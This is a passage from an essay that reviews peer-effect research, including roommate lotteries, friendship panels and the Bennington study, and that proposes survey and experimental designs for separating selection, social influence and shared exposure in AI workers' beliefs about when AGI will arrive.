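Lotteries remove selection more thoroughly than moves do, because nobody chooses their peers. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) studied one at Dartmouth College. Starting in 1993, the college sorted first-year students' forms into piles by gender and by their answers to four questions about smoking, music, late hours and tidiness. Staff then shuffled each pile by hand and assigned rooms from it.

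Sacerdote studied 1,589 students in the classes of 1997 and 1998. Their math scores from before college were unrelated to their roommates' scores, as expected when roommates are assigned by lottery. In some of the earlier classes, where roommates were not assigned randomly, the scores were clearly related (a t-statistic of 5.0, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). Similar college grades among roommates in those classes would therefore not show whether they had influenced each other.

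#### What changed

Students whose roommate's first-year average was one point higher on the four-point scale had first-year averages 0.12 points higher. That figure overstates one student's influence on another, because roommates affect each other. In a room of two, if the influence is equal in both directions and nothing else links the students' grades, a one-point rise in one student's average raises the other's by only about 0.06 points.

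To avoid this problem, Sacerdote also looked at roommates' academic records from before college, which the student could not have affected. Having a roommate from the top quarter of the class by this measure raised a student's first-year grade average by about 0.06 points. By the final year, students' grades were no longer related to those of their first-year roommates.

The effect on social life was larger and lasted longer. Students were about 8 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity, a sorority or a similar house if their first-year roommate did. They could not join until their second year, when only 16% still shared a room with any of their first-year roommates. When both roommates joined, they chose the same house 27% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

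Which peers mattered also depended on the outcome. For grades, only roommates seemed to matter. A randomly chosen student from the same floor had no measurable connection with a student's grades, which also makes a noisy building or poor lighting a less likely explanation for the link between roommates' grades. For joining a fraternity, the share of the whole dormitory who joined had a much larger effect than the individual roommate, so a study of roommates alone would have missed most of this influence.

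#### What did not change

Roommates had no detectable effect on a student's choice of subject, whether they played sport for the college, or whether they graduated late. In two-person rooms, both students chose a humanities subject in 13% of cases, compared with the 12% expected if they had chosen independently.

The finding for economics is more precise than the one for college sport. The estimated effect of having a roommate who took economics was −1.8 points, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 3 points. For college sport, the estimate was 4.5 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on joining a fraternity. The evidence for Sacerdote's suggestion that peers may matter less when a decision bears directly on a person's career therefore comes mainly from the choice of subject.

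Studies with the same design have found different patterns at other colleges. At Dartmouth, students in the middle half of the class academically did about equally well with any roommate, while those in the bottom quarter did better with a roommate from the top quarter than with one from the bottom quarter. *Peer Effects in Higher Education* compared roommates at three colleges. At two of them, students with middling admission test scores got somewhat worse grades if their roommate's score was in the bottom 15%.

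### Friends and future friends

Denise Kandel (1978) studied selection and influence together among friends who had chosen each other, as most friends do, rather than being randomly assigned. She surveyed pupils at high schools in New York State at the beginning and end of a school year and asked them to name their best friend. Because nearly everyone took part, she could compare each pupil's answers with the friend's own. Pupils asked to describe both themselves and their friends would probably have made the pair sound more alike than they were.

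Kandel compared pairs who stayed friends, pairs who became friends between the two surveys, and pairs whose friendship ended. She measured how alike they were in marijuana use, minor delinquency, educational plans and political orientation.

A hypothetical example shows how comparing pairs of pupils before and after they become friends separates selection from influence. Suppose that two pupils picked at random agree about going to university 50% of the time. Pairs who will become friends by spring already agree 60% of the time in the autumn, and this rises to 70% by spring. The first ten points came before the friendship, so they must reflect selection or something that goes with it. The next ten came as the friendship formed and look like influence. Suppose also that friends who are about to fall out agree only 52% of the time. Once they fall out, the remaining friends look more alike even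 if nobody has persuaded anyone, much as resignations can make a lab's staff more uniform.

Kandel found that future friends were already similar, that friends grew more alike, and that dissimilar friends were more likely to part. She concluded that selection and influence contributed about equally to the similarity between friends, so attributing all of it to influence would have overestimated influence by a factor of about two. The textbook chapter *Homophily* notes that political leanings were less useful than the other three characteristics for predicting which friendships would form or end. Many people in San Francisco work on AGI and talk about it, so beliefs about AGI may affect friendships there more than political leanings affected friendships among teenagers in the 1970s.

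Jaccard, Blanton and Dodge, in *Peer Influences on Risk Behavior*, followed about 1,700 pairs of close friends in grades 7 to 11 for a year and studied their sexual activity and binge drinking. They allowed for selection and also for shared exposure, which they called "parallel events", and found that friends had a small but reliable influence on these behaviours. Surveys taken at a single time had suggested a moderate to strong influence.

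### Matching users of an online service

Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) followed 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network day by day as some of them adopted a new mobile service. People whose friends used the service were much more likely to adopt it, as they would be if it had spread from friend to friend.

Aral and colleagues used matching to estimate how much of this was homophily. They matched each user who had a friend who had adopted the service with a user who had no such friend but had been equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics including age, location and past online behaviour. They then compared how often the two groups adopted the service. They repeated the matching over time because the network and the set of adopters kept changing.

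Suppose that 80 of 1,000 users with an adopting friend take up the service within a month, compared with 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen users without one. Friends seem to account for 70 of the 80 adoptions. But if 40 of 1,000 matched users without an adopting friend also take it up, friends account for at most 40. The other 30 of the 70 reflect the kind of person who has adopting friends.

In a real network, Aral and colleagues found that earlier methods overestimated the influence of friends by 300% to 700%, and that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes their result as an attempt at an upper bound on social influence. Shalizi and Thomas's objection about unmeasured traits still applies to the influence that remained.

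Later work suggests that hidden traits do inflate estimates of peer influence. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) used machine learning to infer people's preferences from the items they had adopted before, then matched people on those preferences. This reduced the estimated influence of peers significantly more than matching on earlier adoptions or other observable characteristics. Better measures of hidden traits may reduce the estimate further.

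Matching can also remove some of the social influence a study is trying to measure. If Marcus's friends got him interested in AI in 2022, and a researcher matches him in 2024 with someone equally interested in AI, the comparison leaves out the influence those friends had already had. The upper bound then holds only for influence that came after the researcher measured his interests.

### Bennington College

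In the best-known study of attitudes changing within one community, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed students' political attitudes from 1935 to 1939 at Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont where he taught. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, while most of the teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. Around the 1936 presidential election, about 60% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, as did most of their parents, compared with about 15% of juniors and seniors.

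Selection could have produced this difference, because conservative students might have left early. But Newcomb surveyed many of the same students repeatedly and found that individuals became less conservative as they went through college. A review of conformity research, also titled *Political Conformity*, looks for this kind of evidence, from panels or experiments. Newcomb also compared Bennington with two nearby colleges, Williams and Skidmore, where older students differed much less from new ones. The Depression and the New Deal therefore can't explain the whole change, unless they affected Bennington students differently.

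Even so, the study does not show how much the students persuaded one another, because they also heard the same lectures, read the same books and had the same teachers. Newcomb thought approval mattered, because the students whom others considered most worthy of representing the college were usually among the least conservative. Students may have gained standing by adopting the prevailing views. But confident, sociable students may have been quicker to adopt those views, or students may simply have admired people who agreed with them.

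Newcomb interviewed the students who stayed conservative to find out why. Several hardly noticed that their views were unusual, because they spent their time with a few close friends or had little interest in public affairs. Others knew their views were unusual but cared more about their parents' approval than the college's, or resented the pressure and resisted it. The students lived in the same community, but not all of them used it as their reference group. This is the difficulty Manski described, and a city-wide average would hide it.

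People who resist influence can also move further from their peers' views. *Beyond Contagion* reports that, in frequent measurements of people's psychological states, social contact is associated with several patterns besides growing more alike, and that stable personal traits affect which pattern appears. The data are correlational. If half of a lab's sceptics came to share their colleagues' view and the other half became more sceptical out of irritation, the lab's average view might hardly change.

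#### After college

Newcomb and his colleagues traced the women again in the early 1960s and found that most had kept the attitudes they left college with. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb (1991) reported that in a 1984 follow-up the women, then around seventy, preferred the Democratic candidate for president by about three to one, while women of similar age and education mostly preferred the Republican.

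Newcomb attributed much of this persistence to the company the women chose after college. They tended to marry men and make friends who shared their politics. In a survey taken in 1960, the similarity between these women and their husbands would have looked like pure selection, although some of it began with Bennington's influence on the women 25 years earlier.

Lasting change is also a problem for the movers design, which assumes that people who leave a place lose its effect as readily as newcomers gain it. That assumption roughly held for turnout, which changed symmetrically after moves in either direction, but at Bennington the college's effect lasted after people left. If engineers kept their short timelines after leaving San Francisco, a researcher might conclude that the city had never influenced them, even if it had permanently changed their views.

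### Applying the results to AI workers

Studies that allowed for selection usually found less social influence than a simple comparison would have suggested, but they rarely found none. These findings are a good reason to doubt that selection alone or influence alone explains the agreement in San Francisco, though they can't be used to calculate how much each contributed.

Applying the place shares from Cantoni and Pons to the invented survey's gap of 37.5 percentage points gives a wide range of results. At the lowest share in the table, 6%, the city would account for about 2 points of the gap. At the highest, 44%, it would account for about 17. The shares differ by a factor of about seven even though they come from the same country, decade and method. Nothing indicates which outcome in the table, if any, resembles a belief about AGI.

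A timeline forecast is a claim that evidence can support or undermine, whereas party affiliation is partly a loyalty and joining a fraternity is a choice about how to live. New evidence about AI also arrives every few weeks. This might weaken colleagues' influence, since an engineer can check what they say against the latest model, or strengthen it, if she can't keep up and relies on them to interpret the evidence. States' voting habits changed slowly enough for Cantoni and Pons to treat the difference between two states as roughly fixed for ten years. The median forecast on Metaculus, however, once moved by 26 years in a single year, so the average forecast of the group a newcomer to San Francisco joins may change substantially soon after she arrives.

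An engineer who moves from Toronto to San Francisco to join an AI lab gets new colleagues, a higher salary, shares in the company and access to unreleased models in the same month. Americans who move between states often change jobs too, but about as many go to states with higher turnout as to states with lower turnout, so the effect of a new job on voting can be separated from the effect of the state. If most AI workers who move go to a place where people expect AGI sooner, and nearly all of them move for a job like the engineer's, a place share would combine the effects of the city, the job and the money.

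Studies of assigned roommates avoid that problem, but Dartmouth's lottery included only students the college had already admitted. A lottery that assigned an AI lab's new hires to teams would have the same limit. It could not show how working at the lab would affect people it would never have hired, or how the lab's staff would think if they had all stayed where they were.

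## Data and study designs that could separate the explanations

A lottery inside one lab could not explain the whole gap between San Francisco and elsewhere. Researchers would also need to know what AI workers believed before they applied, how their beliefs changed after they moved, and how the beliefs of similar people who did not move changed over the same period. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts if it acts alone, among people with similar jobs and experience.

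| Measurement | Selection | Social influence | Shared exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry beliefs | Shorter timelines than similar people elsewhere | Same as similar people elsewhere | Same as similar people elsewhere |
| Change with time in the Bay Area | Same as elsewhere | Gradual move towards colleagues' dates | Sudden moves when people get new models, or shares |
| Change after leaving | Same as elsewhere | Drift towards new colleagues' dates, unless the belief has stuck | No drift back, but no further lead over outsiders |
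| Remote staff | Same as office staff | Smaller change than office staff | Same change as office staff with the same access |
| Staff at the lab's other offices | Same as in San Francisco, if the lab hires the same way | Move towards the dates that people in that office give | Same change as in San Francisco, if they use the same models |
| Forecast accuracy | No better than believers elsewhere | No better than the colleagues they copied | Better than outsiders if evidence is the cause, too optimistic if shares are |

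Recording workers' beliefs about AGI when they are hired, and how those beliefs later change, would show how much selection matters. Remote staff and staff in other offices can use the same models without seeing the same colleagues in person, so comparing them with San Francisco staff would help separate social influence from exposure to the models. But people who chose not to move may be less convinced than those who did, and they still read what colleagues at headquarters post.

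Changes in belief after people leave are harder to interpret. A belief can outlast the influence that produced it, as at Bennington, and some people, like Coxon, leave because of what they believe.

The table assumes that what people see inside a lab makes AGI look closer, but it could make AGI look further away. A commenter on *We ran an AI timelines retreat*, a report by the student group UCLA EA, argued that people who build AI systems for real uses run into strange failures that nobody publishes, and so expect AGI later. If he is right, access to unreleased models would lengthen some people's timelines, and something else must explain why they expect AGI soon.

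Forecast accuracy is also an imperfect test, because people inclined to optimism about AI make accurate forecasts in years of fast progress. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. A fair test therefore needs both years in which AI progressed more slowly than most people expected and years in which it progressed faster.

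### A worked decomposition

A researcher could ask three groups of engineers in 2026 how many years away they think AGI is, and ask them again in 2028. The first group never applied to a Bay Area lab, the second applied but did not move, and the third applied and moved.

| Group | Median wait in 2026 | Median wait in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-applicants | 18 years | 15 years | −3 |
| Applicants who stayed put | 12 years | 9 years | −3 |
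| Movers | 12 years | 7 years | −5 |

In 2028, movers expect AGI in 7 years and non-applicants expect it in 15, a gap of 8 years. Six of those years were already there in 2026, before anyone moved, when the two groups expected AGI in 12 and 18 years. The movers' expected wait then fell by 5 years, compared with 3 years for applicants who stayed put, so the researcher attributes the 2-year difference to San Francisco.

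Every group's wait fell by at least three years, but two years of each drop are only the passing of time. Someone who predicts AGI in 2040 both times reports a wait of 14 years in 2026 and 12 in 2028. Subtracting one group's change from another's removes this two-year drop, along with any period effect that was the same for all three groups.

The result assumes that the movers' wait would also have fallen by three years if they had stayed. Nobody can observe that directly, but an earlier survey could make it more or less plausible. Suppose the researcher had also questioned everyone in 2024, and the median wait was 17 years among the applicants who later moved and 15 among those who stayed. Between 2024 and 2026, the movers' wait would then have fallen by five years and the other applicants' by three. If both trends had continued, the movers' wait would have reached seven years by 2028 even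 if they had stayed. Moving would have had no effect, and the two-year difference would be due to selection, because people whose timelines were shortening fastest were the most likely to move.

If the movers had instead started at 16 years in 2024, their earlier lead would have been one year, and San Francisco would account for the other year. Such a trend can't continue for long, though. If the movers' timelines shortened by five years every two years, they would expect AGI in two years when asked in 2030, and their expected wait would be negative by 2032. Several surveys before the move would show whether their timelines were already levelling off.

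Applicants who stayed put are a better comparison group than non-applicants because they started with the same expected wait for AGI as the movers, 12 years. The non-applicants' expected wait fell by three years, or one sixth. With only non-applicants for comparison, a researcher could not tell from the data whether the movers' wait would have fallen by three years without the move, to 9, or by a sixth, to 10. The estimated place effect would be two years in the first case and three in the second.

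The calculation could also count some influence as selection. An engineer in Toronto might have had a 12-year wait before moving because she spent 2025 reading Berkeley forums and visiting friends there. After the move, she could in turn influence people back home. Ogburn uses the term interference for cases where one person's exposure affects someone else's outcome. Suppose movers sent messages home, and without them the wait of applicants who stayed put would have fallen by only two years. The effect of the place would then be three years, and the comparison would understate it.

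Comparing the two years also can't separate the effects of everything that changes with a move, including colleagues, access to unreleased models and company shares. That requires a different comparison, such as one between two offices of the same lab.

### What fellowships and courses have published

Training programmes bring newcomers into AI at known dates and survey them often, so they are a good place to look for AGI forecasts made before and after people join. None appears to have published such forecasts, although several already collect data from participants and could add the question.

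ARENA, which runs a five-week course in London for people entering technical AI safety work, surveyed all 26 people who finished its 2026 course, before the first day and again on the last. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of them said their career goals had shifted at least partly. The published results include no predictions of when AGI will arrive and no comparison group. In the previous cohort, the same measure of confidence rose by only 0.4. Participants repeatedly named shared lunches and dinners as where they learnt most about the wider field. They could easily have picked up beliefs about AGI there, but nobody recorded whether they did.

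MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, compared the career obstacles that scholars reported at the start and end of its winter 2023–24 programme. It contacted the scholars in that programme's extension again about five months after the extension ended in July 2024. If MATS had also asked scholars each time when they expected AGI, their answers would have shown whether their timelines changed during the fellowship and whether the change lasted.

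At a weekend event run by UCLA EA, twelve students from four universities debated AGI timelines and wrote forecasts. Most put AGI less than 15 years away, and the organisers thought a new paper on Gato, a DeepMind model that could do many kinds of task, had heavily influenced the students. The organisers reported no forecasts from the start of the weekend, so it is unclear whether the event changed anyone's forecast. All three explanations could account for the short timelines, because the participants were already interested in AI safety (selection), argued with each other for two days (influence) and had the same new paper in mind (exposure). The organisers wished they had invited more sceptical experts.

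For Harvard's first AI safety course, 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 enrolled. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, 21 of 69 students answered the teaching staff's own questionnaire at the end. ChatGPT's summary of the replies includes "more nuanced views on timelines and risks", which could mean earlier dates, later dates or wider ranges. If the interest form had asked for an AGI forecast, the staff would have had forecasts from before the course for both their students and about 200 interested people who did not take it.

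The clearest before-and-after figures still come from the Harvard book event, where Kestin and Soares asked how dangerous AI was but not when AGI would arrive.

### Designs that researchers could carry out

#### Surveying applicants before decisions

Labs and fellowships could ask all applicants for an AGI forecast before choosing among them, then ask everyone again a year or two later, including the people they rejected. The answers would show where selection happens, that is, whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply, get an offer or accept one. ARENA received 571 applications for its 2026 course and took more than five weeks after the deadline to announce its decisions, so it would have had time to ask applicants two extra questions.

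Applicants may misreport their beliefs because they want to get in. Marcus might guess that an AI lab prefers people who take AGI seriously, and write 2032 although he believes 2055. If he later came to expect AGI soon, the researcher would see little change in his answers, and would overstate selection and understate influence. An outside researcher could hold the answers and promise never to show them to the employer, but some applicants would not believe the promise. Applicants are also unusual before anyone selects among them. ARENA deliberately advertises in narrow channels so that most of the people it reaches already know something about AI safety. Researchers would have to find and survey non-applicants separately.

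#### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A regression discontinuity design could help separate the explanations. Suppose a lab hires everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100 on a coding test. Applicants who scored 71 are probably much like those who scored 69, including in their beliefs about AGI. If the two groups' forecasts differ two years later, the job and the move to San Francisco are the likely reasons.

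Too few applicants score near the admission cutoff to compare those just above it with those just below. If 571 applicants' scores were spread evenly over the scale, each point would contain about six people. To get 142 people on each side, a researcher would have to include everyone between 45 and 95, and a person who scored 45 may differ in many ways from one who scored 95. Programmes also seldom rely on a single score. ARENA follows its coding test with interviews, in which an applicant's views may affect the decision. A person who just misses one Berkeley fellowship may also join another there a month later, which would weaken the comparison.

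#### People who got in but could not go

ARENA selected 35 people for its 2026 course, but eight could not attend because of personal circumstances. All 35 had passed the same selection, so if those who attended and those who didn't later differed in when they expected AGI, the organisers' choices would be unlikely to explain the difference.

But it might reflect the applicants' own choices. Someone who expects AGI in three years may leave a partner behind for a job in San Francisco, while someone who expects it in 20 may stay with their family. Visa refusals leave people less choice, but they affect some nationalities more than others, and timelines also vary by background. AI researchers who studied in Asia, for example, expect high-level machine intelligence years earlier than others. A visa lottery would remove both problems, but the groups would still be small. At eight people a year,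 ARENA would need 18 years to supply 142.

#### Assigning fellows to cities or office groups at random

Fellowships with several sites could assign scholars to them by lottery. The 2024 MATS programme, for example, had 36 scholars across London, Berkeley and remote work. If an organiser asked which scholars would accept any of the three and assigned those scholars at random, differences in their later forecasts could not reflect who had wanted to live in Berkeley.

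Scholars who would accept random assignment to any city may have the weakest ties, and perhaps the weakest opinions. Others might agree and then withdraw if assigned to a city they didn't want. London is a poor control because people at its AI safety offices hear many of the same arguments. An organiser could instead randomly assign scholars to office groups in one building. More people would accept this, but the groups would meet in the kitchen, which would shrink the measured effect.

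#### Two offices with the same models

Comparing a lab's San Francisco and London staff could help separate social influence from shared exposure to unreleased models. Suppose that over two years the median expected wait for AGI falls by five years among the San Francisco staff, by four among the London staff, and by three among similar London engineers at companies without those models. If staff in both offices use the models equally, the models can't explain the one-year difference between the offices, so local influence becomes a better explanation. The one-year difference between the two London groups could come from the models, the lab's shares or its internal culture.

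Staff with the same access may use it differently, and a San Francisco team training the next model will learn things that a London sales team will not. Staff in both offices may also hear the same talks by the chief executive, so some of what looks like exposure would be social influence.

A lab could reduce this problem by staggering a model's release. It could give the new model to half the teams in each office, chosen at random, and ask everyone for a forecast before the other half got it a month later. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would then show the effect of seeing the model. However, the teams would have to avoid talking about the model for a month, which would be difficult. The lab also might not want to publish the result, because competitors could infer something about the model from a sudden drop in staff timelines.

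#### Dated posts and forecasts around a move

Public forecasts are easy to collect. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) compiles forecasts by named people who had each given at least two, with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. A researcher could find people who moved to the Bay Area, collect their forecasts from before and after the move, and compare them with forecasts that other people made in the same months.

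The comparison group is essential because forecasts across the field shift together. In that collection, only Benjamin Todd shortened his timeline during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 shortened it. The forecasts also need exact dates. The chart rounds every forecast to one of four times, and counts one from August 2025 as late 2025. If that forecaster had moved to San Francisco in September 2025, the forecast would appear to come after the move.

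People who publish forecasts tend to enjoy forecasting, and they may post mainly when they change their minds. Polls reach a wider group. In *Quick polls on AI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user said they had "zero expertise" and another thought 25 years "seems about right", with huge uncertainty. Such people are more like Marcus than the well-known forecasters are, but they are less likely to post again after they move.

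Posts can also show who talks to whom, but similar beliefs among friends can't prove influence when hidden traits affect both friendship and belief. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method, used by Elwert and Christakis, that adds a third person who is as similar as the friend but could not have had any influence. For an engineer in San Francisco, this might be someone who will join her team next year. If her current forecast is as close to that person's as to her present teammates', similarity is enough to explain the match. If it is closer to her present teammates', the difference is some evidence of influence. The comparison fails if the team hires newcomers for different reasons than it hired her.

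### How many people a study needs

Most of these designs run into the same problem, which is that too few people take part. Suppose that a study compares how much movers and similar people who stay put change their forecasts, and that the true difference is two years. Individual changes vary a lot, with a standard deviation of six years, so that about two-thirds of people fall within six years of their group's average. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

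n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of a place with no effect would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the study detects a real effect of the assumed size. With these numbers, n = 2 × 7.84 × 36 / 4 = 141.1, so the study needs 142 people in each group, or 284 altogether. It would need four times as many people to detect a one-year effect.

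Recording people's beliefs at entry lets the study use far fewer participants. Suppose that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years and that a person's two forecasts have a correlation of 0.82. The changes then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 100 × 0.18) = 6 years. A researcher who collected only the later forecasts would face the full ten-year standard deviation and need 392 people in each group. She also could not tell how much of any difference between the groups existed at the start.

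Actual programmes are far smaller. If MATS had assigned 12 of its 36 scholars to each of three sites, it could reliably have detected only an effect of almost seven years or more. ARENA would need six cohorts to fill one group of 142. Pooling several years of cohorts would help if every cohort had a comparison group from the same year.

The figure of 142 also assumes that people's changes are independent of each other. In teams of 12 whose members' changes have a correlation of 0.05, Ogburn's formula for the effective sample size implies that a lottery between teams would need about 220 people, or 19 teams, in each condition. In a lottery between two cities, if everyone in a city hears the same local news and their changes have the same correlation of 0.05, a sample from one city would provide no more information than 20 independent people, however large it was. The study could then reliably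 detect only an effect of more than five years. Detecting a smaller effect would require more cities, not more people in Berkeley.

A follow-up survey can fail to detect even a large shift in forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 follow-up with some participants in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Their combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, seven times the two-year effect assumed above. The change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was so small.

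### Missing answers

Some participants will stop replying. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants in an online course attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. If a study of movers also kept 67% of its participants, it would have to recruit 212 people in each group to finish with 142.

If the people who drop out of a study differ from those who stay, recruiting more people does not remove the bias. Suppose that of 100 movers, half expect AGI in 15 years and half in five, for an average of ten. If half of those who expect it in 15 years stop answering, the average falls to 8.3 years, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's answer only with their own earlier answer removes this bias, unless the people who drop out are the ones whose beliefs changed.

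Dropout can be large even within a single evening. At the Harvard event, 129 people answered Kestin and Soares's survey beforehand, and 40 (31%) did not answer afterwards. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose by about six points. If the other 40 had not changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would have been about four points.

A researcher can report a range instead of guessing how the missing movers would have answered. Suppose that 95 of 142 movers reply and that their expected wait for AGI has fallen by five years on average, against three years in the comparison group. If the wait of the 47 missing movers fell by anything from zero to ten years, the average fall among all 142 is between 3.3 and 6.7 years. The effect of the place is then between about 0.3 and 3.7 years. That range rules out very little, so it is usually worth spending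 money to find the people who did not reply.

Others will stay in the study but refuse to give a date. Lab employees may fear that their forecasts will reveal something about what an unreleased model can do, and those who doubt that AGI is near may worry that a manager will see their answers. A commenter on the students' retreat warned that even asking how AGI might be built could spread dangerous ideas.

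Survey researchers can partly protect people's privacy on yes-or-no questions by having each person privately flip a coin, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and say "yes" if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal what that person believes, but researchers can still estimate the overall share. If 80% say they expect AGI by 2030, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 30 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 60%. In this example, the study needs about 2.7 times as many people as a direct question would for the same precision. The method also can't track an individual's beliefs from year to year.

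### Answers that are skewed or change their meaning

Waiting times have no upper limit, so a few people can dominate an average. If nine movers shorten their forecast wait from 12 years to 10 and a tenth lengthens theirs from 40 to 100, the average wait rises by 4.2 years although nine of the ten now expect AGI sooner. If one person in a hundred changes a forecast by 60 years, the variance of the changes roughly doubles, and so does the number of people the study needs. Some people will answer "never", which can't be averaged.

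Researchers could compare medians, because a few extreme answers barely change them. They could also ask for the chance of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2050, which even people who think it will probably never come can estimate. People's answers imply later dates when they are asked for probabilities than when they are asked for years, so researchers should use one format throughout.

The summary statistic researchers choose can also hide a change. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts twice about AI's impact, their average on a ten-point scale rose by only 0.2, but the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Researchers should choose a summary before they see the answers, because picking whichever looks more dramatic will mislead people.

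Changes in what people mean by AGI may be the hardest problem to notice. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, their notes on the Harvard course, Jay, Natalia and Atticus distinguish definitions based on what AI can do from definitions based on its effects. AGI might arrive under the first kind when AI can do 90% of remote jobs at the level of a very good worker, but under the second only when it has replaced half of them. They compare the delay between the two to the slow adoption of electric cars, which one company mass-produced in 1996 but which took another 20 years to reach large numbers of drivers.

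Someone who thinks of AGI as a system that has replaced office workers might forecast 2045, then switch to 2035 after a year among engineers who use the word for what a model can do in a test. Only their definition may have changed. Even well-known forecasters change definitions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that individuals often use different definitions at different times, and it treats a "superhuman coder" and a system that can automate 99% of remote work as similar enough to include. In the forum poll, one user gave 2029 as the "Year of Crazy" and expected some of the events in question to come well before AGI.

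Even if a study printed the same definition above the question every time, Marcus might read it differently after a year at a lab. Researchers could also describe a few imaginary systems in every survey, such as one that can do a lawyer's work but that no law firm has adopted, and ask whether each would count as AGI. If Marcus says no in 2026 and yes to the same system in 2028, part of the ten-year change in his forecast comes from a change in what he means by AGI. He may have picked up the new meaning from his colleagues, so a researcher should record it as a form of social influence, but not as a new belief about how fast AI will improve.
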